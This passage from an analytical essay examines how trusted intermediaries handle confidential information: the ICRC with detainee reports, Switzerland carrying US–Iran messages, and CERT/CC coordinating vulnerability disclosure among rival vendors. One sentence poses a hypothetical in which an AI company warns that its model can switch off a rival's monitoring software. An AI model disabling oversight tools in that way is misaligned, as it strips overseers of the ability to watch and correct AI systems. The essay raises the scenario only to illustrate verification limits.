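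Pohl also thought that Rule 73 seemed to permit a balancing of interests like Hunt's. That is hard to reconcile with the rule's text, which lets the judges consult the ICRC but allows it to refuse. According to the legal website Just Security, the ICRC said it was disappointed and that international law absolutely protected its materials.

Pohl ordered the prosecution to deliver the reports to the court unread so that he could review them in private. According to a defence filing, *Mr. al Baluchi's Motion to Compel Communications* (2019), he later decided that the defence was entitled to everything except the ICRC's recommendations and ordered the rest produced to both sides under seal. Once a court has disclosed some of a custodian's correspondence, lawyers have good reason to ask for more. The same filing requests a different set of ICRC communications, on whether the United States was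 at war with al-Qaeda before the attacks, which the prosecution had refused to provide as irrelevant.

The ICRC had warned that disclosure would endanger its access to prisoners, but its delegates kept visiting Guantanamo. This tests the warning only weakly, because the reports stayed under seal and the government most likely to react was the one whose own court had ordered the disclosure. The case also reversed the usual roles, since the prisoners wanted the court to see the reports and confidentiality protected the government.

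### Silence, leaks, theft and locked doors

The ICRC's worst failure from keeping silent came during the Second World War. In October 1942 its governing committee had information about the deportation and murder of Jews when it considered, but decided against, a cautiously worded public appeal about violations against civilians. Members feared, among other things, for the ICRC's work with prisoners of war, whom a convention protected and whom delegates could visit. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wartime, did not yet exist. *A balancing act* (2019), an article on the ICRC's archives, notes that the organization has been criticized since 1945 for failing to gain access to many concentration camps. Silence achieved almost nothing for the people in those camps, and the ICRC's leaders have since acknowledged the failure.

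In Iraq, ICRC delegates had visited Abu Ghraib and other American-run prisons since the start of the occupation, according to *Crisis of confidence*. In October 2003 they found prisoners at Abu Ghraib naked in dark cells, broke off the visit and demanded an explanation. The ICRC gave the American authorities a summary of its findings in February 2004. The army had opened a criminal investigation in January, after a soldier handed over photographs of the abuse. That May, with the photographs on television, The Wall Street Journal told the ICRC that it was about to publish the ICRC's leaked report, and asked why the organization had not spoken out if it had known about the abuse.

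A later leak concerned 14 prisoners of the CIA. The International Commission of Jurists cites press reports that a confidential ICRC document described the highly abusive conditions in which their captors held and questioned them. The CIA had kept these men in secret prisons, and the ICRC's confidentiality had not persuaded the United States to admit its delegates there. The delegates could interview the men only after their transfer to Guantanamo in September 2006.

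Nobody has publicly shown who leaked either report. Both had gone to American officials, so the leaks don't prove that the ICRC broke its promise. The United States continued to let delegates into its prisons. A custodian may keep its access after a leak if the detaining power believes that someone on its own side was responsible.

In January 2022, the ICRC announced that hackers had breached its systems and reached the data of more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected the information, mostly to help separated families find each other. The hackers had entered through an unpatched flaw about 70 days before the ICRC noticed. The ICRC reported no sign that anyone had published or traded the data, but it had to shut down the systems that families relied on. Legal immunity does not protect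 data from hackers, and people searching for missing relatives cannot judge how secure the ICRC's servers are.

A promise of confidentiality can make visits less risky for a government, but some governments refuse them even when the law requires them. In the first years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, ICRC delegates saw some prisoners of war on both sides but could not reach all of them. After an explosion killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners at Olenivka in July 2022, Russia did not grant the ICRC's request to see the survivors there. Ukraine's president accused the ICRC of doing too little. The ICRC publicly complained about its lack of access that October and was still asking for full access in 2025. UN monitors who interviewed Ukrainian prisoners after their release found that torture was widespread. Diakonia's *Opinion on ICRC Access to All Places of Detention*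 (2024) makes the legal case for visits to Palestinians in Israeli detention and argues that refusing them raises serious concern about ill-treatment.

### Does private dialogue change anything?

Critics say that confidentiality protects abusers. A government can cite the ICRC's visits as proof that it treats prisoners well while keeping the findings secret, as prosecutors at Guantanamo came close to doing in their first reply. The ICRC answers that other organisations already denounce abuses and that its method complements theirs. If it spoke out as they do, it would lose access to prisoners it could still help.

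Whether the Red Cross should condemn abuse publicly depends largely on how many prisoners each choice would spare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is abusing 1,000 prisoners and private dialogue would spare 100 of them. Public condemnation would end the abuse with probability *q*; otherwise, the government would expel the delegates, who could then help nobody. Condemnation would spare 1,000*q* prisoners on average, which is more than private dialogue would if *q* is above 10%. If it also led other governments to restrict visits, and 300 more prisoners were abused elsewhere as a result, *q* would have to be above 40%. The case for silence therefore depends largely on how other governments would react, which is very hard to observe.

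There is little public evidence on how many prisoners dialogue spares from ill-treatment. The ICRC says in its guidelines that, in its years of experience, confidentiality leads to frank talks, but this does not show that prisoners are treated better as a result. The figures for 2017 count visits and detainees rather than results. Even if prisons that admit delegates were more humane, that would not prove dialogue was the cause, since a government that accepts the ICRC's conditions is probably already more willing to improve.

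The ICRC could learn more from its own files by checking how often an abuse that delegates recorded on one visit was still going on at the next, and by comparing prisons that delegates reached early with similar ones they reached late. Outsiders can do some of this for older conflicts, because the ICRC has opened its general archives up to 1975, a period that includes the Algerian war and the Greek military dictatorship.

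Dialogue is most likely to work when the authorities don't know about a problem or lack the means to fix it. A prison director may welcome help with a broken water system, and a minister may be glad to learn that night guards are disobeying orders. Dialogue is much less likely to work when the authorities ordered the abuse. Under the ICRC's guidelines, a deliberate policy of violations can be one ground for public condemnation, but only after the ICRC has exhausted every other reasonable means and met all its conditions for speaking out.

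## How do neutral states carry messages between enemies?

When two governments break off relations, each may ask a neutral state to look after its interests in the other's country. This state, the protecting power, helps stranded citizens, takes charge of the empty embassy and delivers messages. Switzerland has done this for the United States in Iran since 1980. It handles secrets differently from the IAEA or the Red Cross because it doesn't check whether a message is true and isn't supposed to cut anything out. Its usefulness depends almost entirely on delivering messages accurately and privately to the right person.

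### Three governments have to agree

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 sets the basic rules. Under Article 45, summarised in *Breach of Relations and Protection of Interests*, a state that breaks off relations may entrust its embassy and the protection of its citizens to a third state "acceptable to the receiving State". The host must respect the embassy and its archives even in wartime. Article 46, which appears in acts.co.za's *Diplomatic Immunities and Privileges Act, 2001* (2001), lets a state protect the interests of another with no embassy there, again only with the host's prior consent. Neither article mentions secret messages. Neutral states carry them by custom, and the ordinary immunity of the Swiss embassy's own papers and communications protects them legally.

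In wartime, the Geneva Conventions also require protecting powers to monitor how each side treats prisoners of war and civilians, which the ICRC does as well. Additional Protocol I of 1977 sets out a procedure for when the enemies cannot agree on a protecting power. The ICRC can ask one side to list at least five states it would accept as its representative, ask the other side to list at least five it would accept in that role, and then approach any state on both lists. Neither government then has to reject its enemy's candidates one by one. The United States and Iran have never ratified the protocol.

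Even willing governments can take a long time to settle the terms. Iran and Saudi Arabia cut ties in January 2016, and both accepted a Swiss offer to represent each in the other's capital. According to the Swiss government's *Good offices* (2017), talks began that February, and the Swiss embassies signed the agreements in October 2017. An unwilling host can hold up an arrangement by not approving it. Switzerland signed an agreement to represent the United States in Venezuela but left it off its official list, Swissinfo reported, because the government of Nicolás Maduro had not approved it.

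Switzerland had 219 mandates for 35 states in 1943–44, 24 in 1973 and seven by 2019, according to Swissinfo. The best documented remaining mandate is the one for the United States in Iran.

### The line between Washington and Tehran

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Widmer (2020) recounts in *Wie die Schweiz zu Donald Trumps Briefträgerin wurde* that Switzerland hosted two secret meetings in Bern early the next year between American diplomats and two French lawyers acting for moderate Iranians. Swiss officials met the Americans at Zurich airport, slipped them through customs and booked them into a hotel under false names. The meetings produced a plan to free the hostages, but it failed because Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, left the decision to parliament.

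The United States then broke off relations with Iran and made Switzerland its official representative there. Widmer dates the mandate to 24 April 1980, while the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Iran* gives 21 May. On 24 April, the United States launched a helicopter raid to rescue the hostages, which failed in the desert. The Iranian leader Abolhassan Bani-Sadr summoned the Swiss ambassador, Erik-Roger Lang, who swore that nobody in Switzerland had known about the raid. Lang says Bani-Sadr believed him. If Washington had told the Swiss in advance, Lang would have had to lie or lose the mandate, so a messenger has good reason to avoid knowing its client's plans.

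*Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal report by Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon (2020), describes how Switzerland carries urgent American messages to Iran. A message arrives on an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy in Tehran, and the ambassador can then take it to the Iranian foreign minister by hand. The machine runs on a Swiss government network that links Tehran with the foreign ministry in Bern and with Swiss diplomats in Washington. It works only with a key card, which few people below the top rank hold.

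Two enemies could encrypt messages to each other directly, but they would have to use the same cipher, and governments dislike sharing their systems, as *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020) points out. A Swiss cipher solves this problem, but it also lets Swiss staff read the message unless the sender has separately encrypted it for the recipient.

The carrier is supposed to deliver messages unaltered. As one person told Swissinfo about the job, "Nothing of me should be in the message." But according to Hinshaw and colleagues, the ambassador also regularly visits Washington for closed sessions with defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials who want his views on Iranian politics. Iran therefore has to assume that he tells the Americans what he thinks of the people whose letters he delivers.

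Switzerland also has its own interests. It bills Washington about 2 million Swiss francs a year for the work, according to a 2012 estimate cited by Swissinfo, and the access is worth more than the fee. In early 2020, Swiss diplomats were seeking American approval for Swiss banks to finance exports of food and medicine to Iran. Some Swiss politicians think the mandate also distorts Swiss policy towards Iran. In Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026), Senator Franziska Roth calls it the main reason for Switzerland's soft line on the Iranian government. None of this suggests that the Swiss alter messages, and doing so would put the arrangement at risk.

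### After the killing of Qassem Soleimani

On 3 January 2020, an American strike killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Within hours, the United States sent Iran a fax through the Swiss, urging it not to escalate. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered it to Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, early that morning. Zarif replied angrily that Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, was a bully.

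The next day President Donald Trump tweeted that he had picked 52 targets in Iran, including cultural sites, to hit if Iran retaliated. On 5 January Zarif answered on Twitter with a jibe about barbarians, but the same day he telephoned Leitner with a message for Washington that American officials described as more restrained. Iran then fired missiles at two bases housing American troops, killing nobody. Afterwards it sent another encrypted fax through the Swiss, saying the strike was its retaliation and it would go no further, according to Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, which cites The New York Times.

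Former Swiss ambassadors told Hinshaw and colleagues that messages on the Swiss channel between Washington and Tehran are always precise and free of emotion. But an American official had been briefed on Zarif's insult, so somebody passed it on. Passing it on may have been useful, because Washington could see that Tehran had reconsidered when a calm reply followed the furious one. Softening the first reply would have hidden that change.

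The channel's contribution to the outcome is harder to judge. The officials who praised it had used it themselves. Zarif also announced publicly on the night of the missile attack that Iran had concluded its response, and the lack of deaths gave Trump an easy reason to stop. The private messages probably mattered most before the attack, when both leaders were making public threats and neither could back down without the public seeing it. The channel has also carried threats, including an Iranian warning, reported by The Local in April 2024, that American bases would not be secure.

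### The fax of May 2003

Messages caused problems when the recipient could not tell whose words they were. On 4 May 2003, weeks after American troops took Baghdad, the Swiss ambassador Tim Guldimann faxed the State Department a "roadmap", since known as the "grand bargain", for settling almost every dispute between Iran and the United States. Iran would discuss making its nuclear work fully transparent, ending material support for Palestinian armed groups, and turning the Lebanese militia Hezbollah into a purely political organisation. The United States would discuss lifting sanctions and ending its hostility to the Iranian government.

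In a covering letter, Guldimann wrote that Sadegh Kharrazi, an Iranian ambassador with family ties to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, had told him that Khamenei agreed with 85–90% of the roadmap. The roadmap had no Iranian signature. Richard Armitage, then the deputy secretary of state, later told Newsweek that the Americans could not work out which parts were Iran's and which were Guldimann's. Washington didn't answer the proposal and complained to the Swiss that Guldimann had exceeded his mandate.

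The secondhand report that Khamenei accepted 85–90% of the roadmap does not show whether he accepted the points Washington cared about most. Suppose the roadmap had ten points and he rejected one. If he was equally likely to reject any of them, there is a 30% chance that it was one of Washington's top three. The real chance would be higher, because a leader is more likely to object to a painful concession than an easy one.

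Former American officials still disagree about whether this was a serious offer. Doubt about who wrote it doesn't fully explain why Washington didn't respond, because American diplomats were meeting Iranian diplomats in Geneva around that time and could have asked them. Some in the Bush administration didn't want to negotiate with Iran at all, and the confusion over authorship gave them a respectable reason to ignore the fax.

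Keeping the messenger's impressions in a separate document would not have been enough, because Guldimann had already put his in a separate letter. The roadmap needed a named Iranian official to confirm that the government stood behind it. In January 2020 the foreign minister himself gave the reply to the Swiss ambassador, and Washington had no such doubt about who was speaking.

### One of many channels

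The Swiss line was still open when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, but by then it was one of several channels. Oman had mediated two rounds of American–Iranian talks in Geneva that month, with Switzerland only as host.

On 11 March the Swiss closed their embassy in Tehran because they could no longer guarantee the safety of its staff, and the ambassador left Iran by land. The FDFA (2026) said that Switzerland could exercise its mandate from anywhere and would keep the communication channel open, much as it had said when it closed the embassy during the war of June 2025. However, an ambassador in Bern cannot hand a letter to the foreign minister in person. A small team returned to Tehran in April, after consultations with both governments.

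The foreign minister may also be the wrong person to reach, and intelligence officers may know how to contact a commander who never meets ambassadors. In March, Arab officials looking for a way to end the war had trouble finding an Iranian to negotiate with because Israel had just killed the national security chief, Ali Larijani. Egyptian intelligence officers opened a channel to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, and proposed a five-day halt to the fighting, according to Political Wire's *The Back Channel Diplomacy Behind Trump’s U-Turn* (2026), which quotes The Wall Street Journal.

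Pakistan, which represents Iran's interests in Washington, hosted talks in the spring. In *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran*, Welti (2026) argues that neither side fully trusts Pakistan, because it bombed Iranian territory in January 2024 and helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. Welti once ran the Swiss channel, so he is hardly an impartial judge of its rivals. In June, the United States and Iran met at the Swiss resort of Bürgenstock to discuss how to carry out their memorandum on ending the war, with Qatar and Pakistan as mediators. Xinhua reports in *Switzerland says continues to provide discreet, reliable setting for U.S.-Iran talks* (2026) that the Swiss hosts refused to say who was there or what they discussed.

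*Behind the denials* (Vujanovic, 2026) reports that by August, Iran and the United States had not met directly since Bürgenstock and were giving conflicting accounts of their negotiations. In late November, Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said that messages were still passing through Pakistan and Qatar (Dunya News, *Iranian envoy confirms diplomatic contacts with US through Pakistan, Qatar*, 2026). The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported that he also said the exchange had slowed.

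Qatar is not neutral in the Swiss sense, because it hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, but it can do more for the parties than carry messages. Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026) recounts how Qatar mediated a 2023 deal that released $6 billion of Iranian funds in exchange for detained Americans. Qatar also has more to lose. When Iran attacked it in 2026, its foreign minister said the country would not mediate while under fire.

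Daniel Möckli, who heads the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, told Swissinfo in March that outsiders could not tell how much the two governments were using the Swiss channel. It may carry more than anyone admits. The public record suggests that enemies who want a settlement turn to a go-between with influence, and reserve the Swiss channel for messages that must arrive exactly as written.

### Losing the reputation for neutrality

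Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine later wanted Switzerland to represent it in Moscow, but the Russian foreign ministry refused in August, saying that Switzerland had lost its neutral status by joining the sanctions.

Russia did not accuse the Swiss of leaking anything. It also kept Switzerland as the protecting power between itself and Georgia, so its objection was very unlikely to be about Swiss competence. Russia lost little by refusing, because Ukraine's citizens would have been the ones to benefit. A state can serve as a neutral intermediary only if both governments accept it as neutral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told Swissinfo that the sanctions may also have fuelled Iranian fears that Switzerland would freeze Iran's money.

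The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments in more than 100 countries, which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In February 2020, journalists revealed that American and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and could then read the diplomatic and military traffic of many of its customers. The Germans sold their share in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

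The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services published its inquiry that November. It found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company sold weakened machines. The Swiss service later used this knowledge to collect its own intelligence. The committee considered this legal, but criticised the service for withholding what it knew from successive ministers and held the government partly responsible for failing to supervise it.

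Iran, a Crypto AG customer, had suspected the company's machines for years, and in 1992 it arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. Weak machines would have done little harm when Iran was writing to Washington, since the Americans were going to read those messages anyway, but they would have exposed Iran's private messages. If Tehran told its negotiators to demand five concessions and settle for three, an American who read the instructions would know to offer three.

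Yet Iran kept using the Swiss channel after Bühler's arrest and after the revelations of 2020. It may have distinguished between a Swiss company and the Swiss foreign ministry, or decided that a possibly compromised line was better than none. Russia, by contrast, turned Switzerland down over a policy the Swiss had announced openly. In these two cases, at least, taking sides in public harmed Switzerland's role more than a secret betrayal of its customers did.

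### What a messenger can do without technical staff

A diplomat can confirm who handed over a message and who received it, and report how they behaved. Some facts are simple enough for any honest witness to check. When Iran released the last 52 hostages in January 1981, the Americans feared it would hold some back. According to Widmer, Lang boarded the aircraft and collected all 52 signatures before it took off.

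Lang could not have checked the enrichment of a cylinder of uranium in this way, and a modern ambassador could not check an AI company's warning that its model can switch off a rival's monitoring software. It takes an expert to see which details of the warning would reveal how the company tests its models, so the company, not the ambassador, would have to remove them.

Questions are also slow to resolve through a messenger. Zarif's considered reply took two days in a crisis that could have led to war. At that pace, four questions about a technical warning, each depending on the answer to the last, would take eight days to settle if the messenger understood neither the questions nor the answers. A specialist intermediary could answer some of them on the spot.

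Delivering messages securely takes technical expertise, because diplomats cannot tell that a fax machine's encryption is weak by looking at it. The Swiss government always received secure machines from Crypto AG, but the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported in November 2020 that a competitor, Omnisec, had sold weaker devices to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services.

Governments can instead have one party host the talks and another verify the agreement. Switzerland hosted negotiations for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and IAEA inspectors then checked whether Iran complied.

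## How does CERT/CC handle software flaws that competitors share?

CERT/CC, which Carnegie Mellon University set up in 1988, employs people who can judge a technical warning themselves, unlike an ambassador, who has to rely on others to do so. It warns software makers about a flaw before it tells the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It normally publishes after 45 days, whereas the IAEA and the Red Cross mean to keep most of their secrets for good.

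### From one private report to many vendors

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a flaw in a phone maker's photo app. The faulty code is in a library, a ready-made component that opens image files. Competing makers of phones, cameras and printers have built the same library into their products. The phone maker can't fix the library, and the researcher has no practical way to reach everyone who uses it.

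The researcher sends CERT/CC a report through a web form. Analysts try to verify it and decide whether to take the case. CERT/CC says they turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. This report is a good candidate because CERT/CC gives priority to flaws that affect several vendors, according to its *General Policy Questions*. CERT/CC may also take a case because a vendor has been silent for about two weeks, the flaw could cause damage nationwide, or the reporter wants to stay anonymous.

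CERT/CC next contacts the library's developers, who have to write the original fix, and looks for the companies that must build it into their own products. There may be no full list of these companies. The search is harder still when many companies have made the same mistake separately, since each needs its own fix. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes one such case, in which staff identified more than 23,000 vulnerable Android apps and dealt with thousands of vendors.

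CERT/CC used to communicate with each vendor separately, using software that sent each one an individual encrypted email. It introduced two vendors only if both were interested. This kept rivals apart, but every question had to pass through CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *Communication Topology* calculates that ten participants would need 45 separate conversations if they all wrote to one another directly. Since 2020, CERT/CC has opened a private message board for each case on a website called VINCE and invited the reporter and the vendors to join. The companies can now test a fix together without waiting for someone to relay their messages. However, they also see much more of each other, and coordination stops if the website goes down.

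While the case is open, participants observe an embargo, an agreement not to publish. The library's developers privately pass their fix to the companies that use the library. One or two weeks before the agreed date, CERT/CC shares a draft of its public advisory for comment. The flaw also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so everyone can tell they are discussing the same one.

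### Who sees what

CERT/CC applies the need-to-know principle fairly loosely in a shared case. Every participant can read the original report, according to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*. CERT/CC more carefully protects the reporter's identity and each vendor's statement on whether its products have the flaw.

| Party | What it learns before publication | What it learns at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Progress of the case and the draft advisory | Each vendor's status and statement |
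| Library's developers | The full report, and the reporter's name unless the reporter objects | The same |
| Competing vendors | The full report and the discussion, but not whether a rival is affected unless the rival shares it | The same |
| CERT/CC's sponsors, outside experts and critical infrastructure at risk | Whatever CERT/CC chooses to tell them | The same |
| The public | Nothing | The flaw, any fix, and each vendor's status and statement |

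Under CERT/CC's older *General Policy Questions*, everyone in a case could see whether a vendor was affected, but under the newer *For Vendors*, only the coordinators see this by default. Competitors also can't infer that a vendor is affected from its presence in the case, because CERT/CC often invites vendors whose products turn out to be safe.

Companies can report flaws too. If a phone maker finds a flaw in a software library that other vendors also use, CERT/CC can keep the phone maker's name from them. The phone maker may not want its competitors to know which library it uses or how closely it tests that library.

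A reporter has less control over disclosure at CERT/CC than at the ITDB, where the reporting government decides who may read its narrative. Anyone who submits a flaw to CERT/CC accepts that CERT/CC has the final say over the case and its own advisory. The reporter can still publish at any time, so either side can end the secrecy without the other's consent.

### Why the secret expires

Under its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. This is much the same as the 45-day rule it announced in October 2000, which Menke (2000) reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*.

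A publication deadline makes stalling riskier for a vendor. If CERT/CC stayed quiet until the vendor was ready, the vendor could put off the expense of a fix indefinitely while its customers ran a risk they knew nothing about. Suppose, for illustration, that a fix would cost the vendor 5 and publication of an unfixed flaw would cost it 20. With a deadline, ignoring the report saves 5 but costs 20 if CERT/CC publishes, so stalling is worthwhile only if the vendor puts the chance of publication below 25%. CERT/CC can carry out the threat because it doesn't need the vendor's cooperation to publish.

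The threat of publication would lose its force if coordinators gave more time to every vendor that asked. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats the embargo as a courtesy to the vendor and advises coordinators to consider the vendor's past conduct when deciding whether to extend it. A vendor that has cooperated and can explain the delay may get an extension, but one that has made no progress despite ample time should not expect one.

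CERT/CC publishes early if attackers are already using a flaw, because the embargo then hides it only from the people who need to defend themselves. It allows more time when a fix requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Under its policy, an especially serious threat is likely to shorten the schedule, but its *Disclosure Timing* lists severe impact, especially on critical infrastructure, as a reason to delay publication. A vendor with a very dangerous flaw therefore can't be sure whether severity will speed up or delay publication.

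Publishing an unfixed flaw puts users at risk. CERT/CC defends the practice by arguing that researchers would otherwise publish flaws on their own, often with working attack code, to force the vendor to act. It thinks a 45-day deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would speed up repairs. The argument is plausible, but it is based on CERT/CC's experience rather than a comparison of different deadlines.

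Competitors also disagree about when to publish. A camera maker that has finished its update wants to protect its customers at once, but its announcement would expose customers of a printer maker that needs another two weeks. According to CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization*, coordinators remind the faster company that there will be other cases, and that vendors who repeatedly publish early tend to be left out of them. Coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor they don't trust to cooperate, although that leaves the vendor's customers unprotected on publication day.

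Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, as with the IAEA's restricted reports. CERT/CC therefore advises shorter embargoes for larger cases, even though they take the longest to fix.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Companies don't have to use CERT/CC, and they bypassed it in the best-known case of flaws that rivals shared, Meltdown and Spectre. These were flaws in the design of computer processors. A Google team reported them to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found them independently. Over the following months, the largest cloud companies and the makers of the main operating systems joined the group, which planned to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed unusual changes to the code. The press reported the flaws on 2 January, and the companies made their announcement the next day,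 216 days after Google's first report.

CERT/CC learned about the flaws when the public did. Its first advisory told people to replace their processors, which hardly anyone could do. It soon advised installing updates instead. A few weeks' notice would probably have prevented the mistake.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Smaller competitors got no advance notice either. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, had to start work on fixes after attackers could already read about the flaws.

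The arrangement preserved secrecy fairly well, since a large group of rivals kept quiet for seven months. But the companies chose who joined, and they chose the partners who mattered most to their own products. A neutral coordinator would have had more reason to look after the small ones. Involving one would also have meant that more people knew, and CERT/CC might have told its sponsors in the US government. Coordinated disclosure does not stop a company from leaving the coordinator out to avoid this.

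### The Tor research

In 2014, the Tor Project suspected researchers in the coordinator's own organisation of attacking its users. The project maintains the software for Tor, a network of volunteers' computers that hides the identities of its users, who include dissidents, journalists and criminals. The researchers, who worked in the university's CERT division, had found a way to unmask some of these users and planned to present it at a conference that August. The university had not approved the material for release, and the organisers cancelled the talk in July. Later that month, the Tor Project announced that a group of computers had been attacking its users from January until early July. It complained that it had spent months trying to get details of the flaw from the researchers.

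The FBI obtained the data by subpoena. In February 2016, a federal judge confirmed that the university's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, had identified the internet address of a man accused of helping to run an online drug market. The Defense Department had paid for the research. The Tor Project had alleged that the FBI paid at least $1 million for the attack. The FBI called this inaccurate, and the university said it complied with lawful subpoenas and received no money for doing so.

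The researchers had collected the data themselves, so the case doesn't show that the FBI obtained flaw reports that others had given CERT/CC in confidence. But they worked for an organisation that asks people who find flaws to warn the software's maker privately and help it with a fix, and according to the Tor Project they did neither. The subpoena is a more general problem, because CERT/CC has nothing like the Red Cross's immunity from giving evidence, and an American court could demand a reporter's identity in the same way. Reporters are better protected if they use a pseudonym and a throwaway email address, as CERT/CC suggests, than if they rely on a promise of confidentiality.

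### Neutral between companies, but not between governments

CERT/CC has no product to sell and little reason to favour one vendor over another. Its claim to neutrality between governments is weaker. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), a CERT/CC report on a protocol for sharing cases between organisations, acknowledges funding from the Department of Homeland Security and describes the Software Engineering Institute as a research centre sponsored by the Defense Department.

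CERT/CC's disclosure policy lists "sponsors" among those who may hear about a flaw before publication, and it sets no limit on what they may do with the information. The US government both defends computer systems and breaks into them, and knowing about an unfixed flaw helps with either. The possibility of early notice is enough to worry a foreign vendor, even without evidence of abuse.

China's rules create a similar problem but leave less to discretion. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher may therefore warn an American company about its own software but may not ask CERT/CC to coordinate. In December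 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after its staff told the foreign developers of Log4j, a widely used free software component, about a serious flaw in it without promptly telling the ministry.

In the image library case, if CERT/CC invites a Chinese phone maker on the first day of a 45-day embargo, the Chinese government may know about the flaw by the third day and have six weeks to use it. If CERT/CC leaves the company out, its customers, many of whom live outside China, will have no protection on the day of publication. The risk of inviting the company is the same however trustworthy it is, because it has to obey the law. A shorter embargo would reduce the advantage to both governments but would give every vendor less time.

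The CVE catalogue also depends on US government funding. The non-profit MITRE runs it under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day, and CISA extended it at the last minute. A lapse would soon have left rival vendors without a shared way of naming new flaws, though it wouldn't have exposed any secrets. European organisations responded by building up alternatives, and a year later the European Union's cybersecurity agency was seeking a senior role in the programme.

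CISA, a US government agency, sponsored VINCE while CERT/CC hosted it. CISA now sponsors, hosts and manages the replacement, VINCE-NT, which has been live since 17 September 2026, according to French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Active cases were to move over within weeks, while older ones stay on the original site. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, lists easier reporting and better protection of sensitive data among the improvements CISA promises. Neither journalist reports what role CERT/CC will keep or whether its rules on what rivals can see carry over. For a foreign vendor, the host is now the US government itself rather than a university that the government pays. The practical difference may be small, but it is harder to call the new host neutral.

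### More flaws than coordinators can handle

AI has made it much easier to look for flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company counted 5,045 published flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. CISA counted more than 67,000 new CVE entries by September, and experts expect 96,000 by the end of the year. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery.

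These figures cover all published flaws, including those that people found without AI and those that never went through CERT/CC. A vendor that finds and fixes a flaw in its own product doesn't need a coordinator, and a handful of vendors account for many of this year's entries. Still, if reports to coordinators have grown at a roughly similar rate, staff numbers probably haven't kept up.

When reports arrive faster than a team can assess them, the backlog can soon use up most of the 45 days. Suppose a team can assess 40 reports a week and normally receives 30. If the number doubles to 60, the queue grows by 20 a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks, which is five weeks' work. A new report then waits 35 days before anyone reads it. Under CERT/CC's policy, the 45 days start with the initial report, so the vendor would have only ten left. Under its guide for reporters, they start with the first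 attempt to contact the vendor, so the vendor would have all 45 days, but the flaw would stay secret for 80. Without a backlog, the two starting points are almost the same.

A long wait is also becoming more dangerous. If one person's AI system can find a flaw, someone else's probably can too, and CERT/CC already advises vendors to consider speeding up when a second, independent report arrives. Publication is becoming riskier as well. Google's researchers say attackers are getting better at using AI to study fixes and exploit the flaws they repair. After one flaw discovered by an AI agent was announced, they saw the first attackers using it within four days and five more groups within a week. If the camera maker publishes its fix two weeks before the printer maker, the printer maker's customers could be under attack for most of that time.

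The US government's main response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes how it checks AI-generated reports and removes duplicates before they become cases. This directly addresses the queue, because ten people using similar AI tools may well report the same flaw. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

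Gold Eagle is a weaker custodian than CERT/CC in one respect. The government launched it without specifying how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Defense Department participates. A collection of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for spies, and it becomes more valuable as AI adds flaws to it faster.

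CISA also published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE entries. Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures outsiders would need to measure progress.

### Flaws in AI systems

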